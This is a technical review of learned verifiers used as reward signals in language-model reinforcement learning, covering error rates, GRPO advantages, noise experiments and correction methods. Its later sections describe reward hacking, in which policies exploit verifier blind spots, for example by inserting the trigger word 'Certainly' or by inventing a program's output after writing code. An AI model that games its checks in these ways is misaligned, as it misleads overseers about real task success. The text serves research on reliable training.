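# Learned scalar verifiers as reward signals in reinforcement learning: reliability and safe uses

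## What a learned scalar verifier is and what its score is used for

A learned scalar verifier is a trained model that takes a task and a proposed answer and returns one number estimating how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers of large language models use these verifiers when they have no exact way to check an answer, or when the exact check is too rigid. Much of the interest comes from using this number as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received higher rewards. The number also has uses outside training, such as picking the best of several answers or deciding which answers should get a more resource-intensive check.

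*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) works through a school maths problem. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but Tim gets 20 per cent off both for bundling them. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so he pays $26 in total and saves $34. Suppose a language model produces four answers. In the first, it works the problem correctly and ends with "34". In the second, it does the same but ends with "thirty-four dollars". In the third, it overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and gets 42. In the fourth, it prices the bundle at $18 and Netflix at $8, but the two errors cancel out and it gets 34.

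A rule-based verifier is a program that checks an answer by fixed rules, here by comparing the final result with a stored one. If it requires an exact string match, it accepts both answers that end in the digits 34, even though one contains errors that cancel out, and rejects both "thirty-four dollars" and 42. A human grader would accept "thirty-four dollars", reject 42, and probably mark down the answer with the errors. A learned verifier gives each of the four answers a numerical score, which depends heavily on the verifier used. Zhang and colleagues scored the answer 42 with two learned verifiers. One returned 0.999, which indicates near certainty that the answer was right. The other, which wrote out a check before its verdict, returned 0.0015.

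When a task has a fixed result, there is a strong case for checking answers with rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the language model's developers use rules wherever possible because rules resist manipulation. But a rule-based program can reject a right answer if the author of the rules didn't anticipate every equivalent form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90° in geometry, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Outside mathematics and code, there is often no stored result to compare with, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes nearly all the verifiers in use there as proxies, including rubrics, learned judges and hand-built checkers. People could grade many of these cases, but not the hundreds of answers that a training run can produce at every step. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues,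 2026) surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robots and found the same trade-off throughout: the less effort a verdict takes and the more often it is given, the less a high score reveals about the task.

### How a verifier learns to score

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues set out a method that later work still broadly follows. They briefly fine-tuned a language model on 7,500 school math problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it, and labelled each solution right or wrong based only on its final answer. Then they trained a second model to predict the label. The usual penalty in this kind of training is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one, where r is the model's score, between 0 and 1. This penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The penalty for an incorrect solution is 0.69 if the model scores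 it at 0.5, and 6.9 if the model scores it at 0.999. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by final answer marks a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer through two errors that cancel out.

Developers can also train on comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a later reasoning model from the same company, describes a reward model for helpfulness that learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses assigned at random, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear margin. The standard formula for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding 5 to every score leaves the probability unchanged. A model trained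 this way can therefore rank answers well even though its raw score is not a probability. It is a verifier only to the extent that the preferred answer in each pair was the correct one; a model that learned helpfulness is closely related but scores helpfulness rather than correctness.

A model can produce the score in several ways. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and rescaled the model's raw output for that token into a score. Zhang and colleagues ask the model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability that the next token is "Yes". Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ask for a mark on a 20-point scale and average all the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of 18 and a 40 per cent chance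 of 12, and gives another answer 90 and 10 per cent for the same marks. Taking the most likely mark would score both answers 18, but the weighted averages are 15.6 and 17.4, or 0.77 and 0.86 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Kwok and colleagues also average over repeated runs and several criteria. Their verifier is a general language model with a suitable prompt, and what it has learned comes from its ordinary training, not from extra training as a verifier.

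### What the verifier sees and how it reaches a verdict

A learned verifier's task depends on whether it is given a reference answer. With a reference, it only has to judge whether two answers match, such as "thirty-four dollars" and "34". Huang and colleagues study this kind of verifier as a remedy for the rigidity of string-matching rules. Without a reference, the verifier has to find the error in the working or, in effect, solve the problem itself, as in the work of Cobbe and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3's training used a reward model in both ways. The reward model compared free-form answers with a known result where one existed, and judged tasks such as creative writing from the question and response alone.

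Verifiers also differ in how much of an answer each score covers. A whole-answer verifier returns one number for the complete solution. A process reward model scores each step, and a good one should mark Tim's solution down at the line where the bundle costs $18, even though the final 34 is right. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a typical way to train one for questions about images. People or programs label the correctness of every step, and the model learns to predict each label from the image, the question and the steps so far. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier that produced a score after every token, but all the labels came from the final answer, so they gave no direct information about where a solution went wrong. Getting a single number from step scores requires combining them, and the choice of method matters. *VeriGate* (2026) compares against one method that multiplies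 them, which turns three steps at 0.9 into a total of 0.73.

A discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly, while a generative verifier writes out reasoning first. One of each kind scored Tim's answer of 42. In the generative version that Zhang and colleagues built, the model wrote a check of the solution, recomputed the bundle at $16, and then answered "No"; the score of 0.0015 is the probability of "Yes" averaged over many separately written checks. (Zhang and colleagues also call their plain Yes/No model generative, because they train it to predict the next token. Huang and colleagues draw the line at written reasoning, which is more useful when the concern is how an answer can affect its verifier.) The generative verifier in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) can also run Python code, and it checks a solution both forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion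 before answering "True" or "False". Written reasoning takes more computing time and, as Huang and colleagues point out, text in the answer can steer it, whereas a direct verdict leaves no reasoning to steer.

### The training loop and its two rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer sampled from it during training a rollout. Training repeatedly samples rollouts, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. Each step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and a verifier scored every rollout. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each score with the average for the same question and adjusted the policy to make above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less so. The next step sampled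 from the adjusted policy, and the run continued for 10,400 steps. The verifier was a set of rules, but a learned one can be used in the same way.

The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. The true reward is what the designer wants, usually real correctness, and training does not have access to it. The two differ wherever the verifier errs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, sort errors by direction. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the verifier scores as correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it scores as wrong. When the verifier returns a score rather than a verdict, both depend on the threshold for acceptance. Tim's 42, scored at 0.999, is a false acceptance at almost any threshold, while a correct answer scored at 0.6 is a false rejection only if the threshold is higher than 0.6. Both also depend on the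 true reward. Accepting the 34 that was reached through mistakes that cancel out is an error if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only the right number.

Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random errors from errors tied to some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular opening phrase. A false acceptance is an exploitable error if the policy can learn to produce the property that triggers it, which is not possible when the error is random.

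In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on automatic checks), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) divide a policy's answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and rejected ones. They assume for simplicity that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If each accepted answer earns 1 and each rejected answer 0, the average proxy reward is the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted errors, regardless of the split between them. If a policy starts with 60 per cent correct answers and 10 per cent accepted errors, its proxy reward is 0.70. If training moves it to 50 per cent correct answers and 35 per cent accepted errors, the proxy reward rises to 0.85 while the true reward falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Reward hacking is this kind of rise in proxy reward while the true reward falls or, in the milder form, stalls. The term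 does not imply intent on the model's part, since the update reinforces whatever scored well.

### Uses of the score

The most direct use of the score is as the reward. Among rollouts for the same question, training reinforces those with higher scores more strongly. Kwok and colleagues use their averaged scores as rewards for a robot policy and for mathematics. They also use them to pick the best of several attempts and to track an agent's progress on a task.

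A gate uses the score only to decide whether an answer may earn a reward, enter a dataset or reach a user. If the threshold is 0.9, an answer scoring 0.99 gains nothing over one scoring 0.91. During reinforcement learning, something else, such as a rule-based check, must then supply the reward. If passing the threshold itself earns the reward, the gate is just a coarse reward, and the policy can learn to pass it.

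The common method for choosing among samples is best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions per test problem. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores and doesn't change the model that generated the samples, but a wrong answer scored at 0.999 will still outrank most right ones.

Routing uses the score to decide what handles a case next. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) covers cases where the final check is reliable but resource-intensive. A score that takes fewer resources comes first, and the key quantity is the probability that an answer with that score would pass the final check. In *R2V Agent* (2026), a separate learned router decides when a small language model should get help, using the verifier's score as one of several inputs.

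These uses are sometimes combined in practice. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a learned verifier checks only the answers that a rule-based verifier has rejected. VeriGate uses its step scores only when the outcome check has given zero to every rollout for a question. In both designs, a learned score acts as a reward for only part of the data.

### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether training should maximise a learned score at all, or whether such scores should only gate and route. Some studies conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others report complete collapse. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are consistent once the type of verifier error is considered, particularly whether the policy could exploit it. That leaves open what a developer should do with a verifier whose errors nobody has yet characterised, and developers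 have answered this differently.

DeepSeek-R1 used no learned scores in the reward for mathematics, code and logic, because neural reward models were observed to be prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and retraining them would have taken more resources and added complexity. It did use learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on that signal was found to carry a risk of hacking.

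Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that imperfect verification can support effective training, at least in the settings they tested, which were mostly programming tasks. Most of the verifier errors they studied were random flips that they injected themselves, and they note that such flips do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

Others use the learned score as the reward and add safeguards. Ten months after the DeepSeek-R1 report, the same company published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in which a learned verifier of mathematical proofs supplies the training signal for the model that writes them. A second check, which the developers call meta-verification, is meant to catch faults that the verifier reports but that aren't in the proof. The developers also keep improving the verifier with newly labelled proofs as the proofs become harder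 to check.

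## How verifier errors change the training update

GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, converts the scores for one question into advantages before it updates the policy. A positive advantage pushes the policy towards a rollout, and a negative one pushes it away. For rollout i the formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

where r_i is the rollout's reward, the mean and standard deviation (std) cover all the rollouts for that question, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

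### One error in a group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts, two of them correct, and the verifier assigns a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. With a perfect verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

If the verifier also accepts one of the six wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48. The three accepted answers each get about +1.29 and the five rejected ones about −0.77. Training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each correct one, because the formula uses only the rewards. The error also reduces the reinforcement of each correct answer by about a quarter.

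If the verifier's only mistake is a false rejection of one of the two correct answers, the remaining correct answer gets +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38. Training then discourages the rejected correct answer but does not reinforce any wrong answer.

False acceptances matter most on hard questions. If all eight rollouts are wrong, a perfect verifier rejects them all, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. If the verifier accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the question's entire contribution to the update comes from the error.

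A learned scalar verifier can make matters worse because its scores are not limited to 0 and 1. Suppose it scores the two correct answers at 0.9, five of the wrong ones at 0.1 and the last wrong one at 0.999. The correct answers each get an advantage of +1.21 and the overrated wrong answer gets +1.45, so the update reinforces the wrong answer more strongly than either correct one. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their order.

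### Error rates and the signal factor J

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. On average, then, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong answer earns the false acceptance rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

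which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin flip has a J of 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. Gupta and Joshi explain why the difference is what counts: subtracting the group mean removes whatever reward all answers earn regardless of correctness, and the remaining signal is proportional to J. Dividing by the standard deviation then adds a further factor.

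Most rewarded answers can be wrong even when J is high. Suppose the policy is right 2 per cent of the time on a hard set of questions, and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are correct and the verifier accepts 19 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 72 per cent of the rewarded answers are wrong. With the same verifier and a policy that is right half the time, 5 per cent of the rewarded answers are wrong.

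J is 0.90 whether or not the 49 accepted errors share a feature, but the effect on training differs. If they have nothing in common, the verifier will reject most similar answers the next time they come up, so the updates towards them largely cancel out. Training can still succeed in this case, because a correct answer is 19 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. If all 49 share a feature that the verifier reliably accepts, such as an opening phrase, every update towards them reinforces that feature.

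### What theory predicts for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies over a whole training run when errors are random. They write p for the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, and treat training as a smooth flow instead of a series of noisy steps. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

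where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Only J can change sign on the right-hand side, so J alone sets the direction. If it is positive, p falls towards zero and the policy ends up fully correct, however noisy the verifier. If it is zero, the policy drifts. If it is negative, p climbs towards one. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate": noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

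This result depends on three strong assumptions. The verifier's errors must depend only on whether the answer is correct. The policy must already produce some correct answers, since otherwise training has none to amplify. Training must also not use a KL penalty, a common addition that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. With a KL penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a verifier with a J of zero leaves the policy at the reference model's error rate.

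The delay can also be long. By the same analysis, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as the inverse of training time if it sometimes does. Cutting that share tenfold therefore takes about three times as much training in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated unit test results as the truth and flipped individual verdicts at random, at fixed rates. For each setting, they trained the model for two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps, and averaged five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt.

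| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the evidence that noise affects only speed is weaker. After two passes the noisy runs were still behind, which could mean that they were improving more slowly toward the same final performance or that they would level off lower. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end.

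At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections, which may be because they produce a larger σ early in training. The gap between the average advantage of a correct answer and that of a wrong one is J/σ, and σ depends on the share of answers the verifier accepts. Early in training, when the policy is right about 13 per cent of the time, a verifier that rejects 70 per cent of correct answers and all wrong ones accepts only about 4 per cent of answers, so σ is about 0.19 and the gap is about 1.6. A verifier that accepts all correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones accepts about 74 per cent of answers, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.7. The signal is therefore more than twice as strong when the errors are false rejections. That advantage may not last, because late in training the gap is, in theory, larger with the verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

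Other results suggest that more training does not always close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a test on two smaller Qwen2.5 models using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The experimenters injected both kinds of error and used more computing power to sample more rollouts per question, but the accuracy gap persisted. This tests whether computing power can compensate for noise, but it doesn't quite test where very long training would end, because extra rollouts are not extra training steps. Gupta and Joshi also report that in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss. They also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move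 the policy, and restoring it in a short trial raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

### Flipping whole questions or single answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for tolerance to noise in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates a baseline with a second model instead of a group average. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at about 5 per cent and peaked at 75.85 per cent with clean rewards and 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent of questions flipped. Training collapsed at 50 per cent, where the reward carries no information.

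Flipping a share f of the rewards in both directions gives a J of 1 − 2f, so the 40 per cent run had a J of 0.2. The model still learned, which agrees with the theory. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero accuracy on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 30 per cent of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at a J of 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, which held it back even with clean rewards, and limit their conclusion to models with strong reasoning potential.

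They chose to flip whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to do little more than make the reward sparser and slow convergence. Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found that individual flips did more harm. They used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each, taking 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of tests passed. Qwen3 8B reached a best validation reward of 0.900 without noise. With 10 per cent noise, it reached 0.891 when they flipped whole groups of rollouts, 0.864 when they flipped all the tests of individual rollouts, and 0.854 when they flipped single test results. Individual flips also did more harm than group flips in a second model, GLM4 9B. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

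The advantage formula may explain the difference. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative, so in the example above the correct answers would get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, it is still 80 per cent of the clean value, because the nine groups in ten that stay clean outweigh the tenth. If individual rewards instead flip independently at the same rate, about 57 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one error, and each error changes the ranking inside its group. Plesner and colleagues point out that the expected reward is identical under all their noise patterns, so J cannot account for the difference. They caution, however, that the algebra alone does not prove which pattern should train a better model.

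They give a second example of how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose the verifier accepts all the wrong answers in a group with probability 0.1 and, independently, rejects all the correct ones with probability 0.1. The error rates are still 10 per cent, but the group's advantages stay intact 81 per cent of the time, reverse 1 per cent of the time and vanish 18 per cent of the time. They vanish when only one of these errors occurs, because every answer then gets the same reward. The average signal is again 80 per cent of the clean one, but the advantages reverse much less often than in the first example.

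Plesner and colleagues ran most of their repeats with whole-group flips. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run up to 20 per cent noise, was 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and dropped substantially at 40 per cent and above. At 20 per cent noise, the uncertainty is larger than the effect, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In a smaller trial on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the model improved from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30 per cent noise.

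Plesner and colleagues resampled the flips each time a question came up, so a question rewarded wrongly in one pass would probably be rewarded correctly in the next. A real verifier has systematic errors that persist across passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of maths checkers in which failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts. This gives some support to the idea that errors cluster by question, though shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

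### Why results from Qwen models need care

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve under rewards that carry no information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. A random reward has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

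Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that clipping favours behaviour the model already prefers, and Qwen's existing habit of code-like reasoning happens to work well on these problems. The second is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is the strength of the model. Its proponents calculate that clipping is too weak to provide the training signal, and they report gains in some other models too.

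*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a version of the third view. Its experiments compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths and logic. Uninformative rewards failed for Llama on maths and for both models on hard logic problems. The paper concludes that tolerance to bad rewards depends on how well a model can already do the type of task, and that contamination alone cannot explain it. If so, tolerance varies with both the model and the task, which makes it a poor basis for a general rule about how accurate a verifier needs to be.

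The concern applies to the results of Lv and colleagues. In a second experiment, they ignored correctness and rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. The model peaked at 70.21 per cent on MATH-500, less than 2 points below the run in which 40 per cent of rewards were flipped. Its performance later declined as it reasoned in circles until it ran out of space. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning the model learned earlier. If so, the 72 per cent score with flipped rewards is weak evidence that the model learned from the correct rewards, since a reward that ignored correctness did almost as well.

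The code experiments provide stronger evidence. The model that Rad and colleagues trained gained only 0.6 points when J was zero, compared with 8 points from clean rewards, so most of the improvement in that setting depended on informative rewards.

Researchers also disagree about how much training on wrong reference answers harms a model. Earlier work had suggested that a model trained on "100 per cent incorrect" answers ended up only 5 per cent behind one trained on clean data. In a blog post for the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), researchers report that a significant portion of those answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4 per cent of one set of labels built from model answers marked wrong were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. After the researchers removed the correct labels, training on the wrong ones lowered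 test accuracy by more than 9 per cent.

### Errors that are not random

Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on any feature of the question or answer besides the answer's correctness. In the studies they reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematic errors led to a plateau or a collapse when the policy could exploit them, and otherwise gradually reduced accuracy or had a limited effect.

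Wrong reference answers belong to the last group. They are systematic, because the same question misleads the policy at every pass, but the policy can't cause them. In the study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the average score on five maths benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10 per cent and by 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

Weak unit tests can be harmless on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training with the original MBPP tests, which accept some programs that stricter tests reject. Such programs made up 8.82 per cent of the rollouts, and close to half of them had real bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly rewarded code did not grow in any of the three model families tested. It declined slightly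 in one family but did not die out as the theory predicts. The bugs were concentrated on certain tasks, so the tests regularly rewarded bad code on some questions, which the average does not show.

Systematic false rejections remove part of the training signal, and a policy can sometimes learn to avoid them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy switched to Chinese. When a policy can't avoid the rejections, it learns less. With a maths checker's natural false rejections left uncorrected, the policy's final score was 51.82, compared with 54.46 when researchers corrected them.

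A learned verifier's errors depend on what the answer looks like, so random flips may be a poor model of them. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy reached a best reward of 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, still well above its starting point of 0.487, while the scores the verifier gave kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90 per cent of correct outputs, but a larger share of the outputs the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each verifier was tested in only one run, and the two differed in more than their error rates, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap in reward.

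Lv and colleagues found a similar pattern with reward models for helpfulness. They trained models that picked the better of two responses 85, 75 or 65 per cent of the time and used each as the reward. The policy trained with the 85 per cent model had a net advantage of only 4 per cent over the one trained with the 75 per cent model, while the policy trained with the 65 per cent model was clearly worse. Lower accuracy may not be the whole reason, because the 65 per cent model's scores also clustered around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the 85 per cent model's scores. In other settings, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that closer agreement with a reference judge did not consistently identify the best verifier for training.

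### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra can remove the bias. Replace each reward r with

(r − false acceptance rate) / J

and the average corrected reward is exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* calls this kind of adjustment a backward correction. It becomes unstable as J shrinks. With both error rates at 5 per cent, an accepted answer counts as 1.06 and a rejected one as −0.06. With both at 40 per cent, the values are 3 and −2. These are right on average, but any single value is far from the truth, so the policy needs many more samples to benefit.

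Applying the correction before GRPO's normalisation would have no effect. The correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, and normalisation cancels both steps by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that the published methods apply the correction after normalisation.

The same paper offers a forward correction that needs only the false rejection rate. It reweights each answer's contribution so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards. One such set of weights uses the false rejection rate for accepted answers and that rate minus 1 for rejected answers. If the verifier rejects 10 per cent of correct answers, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero, while a wrong answer averages −J. Training therefore pushes the policy away from wrong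 answers and, on average, neither towards nor away from correct ones.

Developers can estimate the false rejection rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the injected errors were false rejections tied to format. The gains were smaller with real verifiers, at 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward and up to 6.7 points on maths with reward models whose error rates were estimated from a labelled sample.

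Both corrections apply the same error rates to every answer. A verifier might wrongly accept 5 per cent of wrong answers overall, but nearly all of those that begin with a particular phrase. The backward correction gives such an answer the same 1.06 as a correct one, because it uses only the verdict and the average error rates. Wrong reference answers cause a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

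The verifier's error rates can also change as the policy changes. In measurements made outside reinforcement learning, a verifier working without reference answers correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. A correction based on the weak model would assume a false acceptance rate of 32 per cent when the rate for the stronger model was 83 per cent. A policy that learns to produce the accepted phrase would also raise the false acceptance rate, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against that kind of error.

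## How training finds and reinforces wrong answers the verifier accepts

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier without information about how the verifier works. If the policy happens to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, the update reinforces whatever led to that answer.

Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase, and the policy opens one answer in 1,000 that way. With 512 rollouts per step, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the phrase appears about once every two steps. If the policy's other answers to the same question are all wrong, only the answer with the phrase is reinforced, but if they are all correct, every answer gets the same reward and the phrase is not reinforced. The phrase therefore becomes more common at first mostly through hard questions.

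The update makes the phrase more probable, so the next steps sample it more often. This growth looks slow at first and then sudden. If the phrase became 10 per cent more common at every step, it would take 24 steps to go from 0.1 to 1 per cent of answers, and only 41 more to reach half of them. By the end, nearly every group contains only accepted answers, so the advantages are zero and the reward does not push the policy away from the phrase.

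Long training runs also sample enough outputs to find rare ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so an output with a probability of one in a million would appear about five times even if training never made it more likely.

### Which accepted errors take over

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier to see which ones a policy would exploit. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 20.6 per cent of test sums right per attempt before training, and 85.6 per cent after 500 steps of 256 rollouts each with the accurate verifier. When the verifier also accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the policy still reached 82.2 per cent after the same number of steps. Accuracy reached 64.3 per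 cent when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", but fell to 0.6 per cent when the word was "python". OLMo3-7B, from another model family, and its 32-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern.

The two words led to different behavior. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Its accuracy stalled because every answer now received the reward, right or wrong. With "python", the policy wrote code for the sum and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced writing code and inventing its output, rather than the working that would have produced correct answers.

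Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers are right more often than others to the same question, and negative if they are right less often. To test whether it predicts the outcome, they picked 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the model's answers before training. They then trained one policy per phrase with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the range of results:

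| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeated the instructions instead of answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Used the phrase at each addition in sound working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Dropped the phrase and answered correctly |
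| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Used the phrase in sound working |

A frequent phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. A rarer phrase, also with a negative conditional advantage, faded, which Egashira and colleagues attribute to correct answers becoming more common without it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rarer, because they became more common along with correct working, and accuracy then levelled off.

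Gupta and Joshi summarize this by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. Both factors matter, but the product isn't a formula for the size of the loss. It is about +0.033 for "to the result" and about −0.008 for "let me verify", yet the first phrase did more damage. The sign of the advantage separates a plateau from a collapse, and the initial frequency determines whether a harmful trigger starts to spread. The frequency threshold is uncertain because the harmful phrases in the table differ in frequency by only a factor of two and each had one run.

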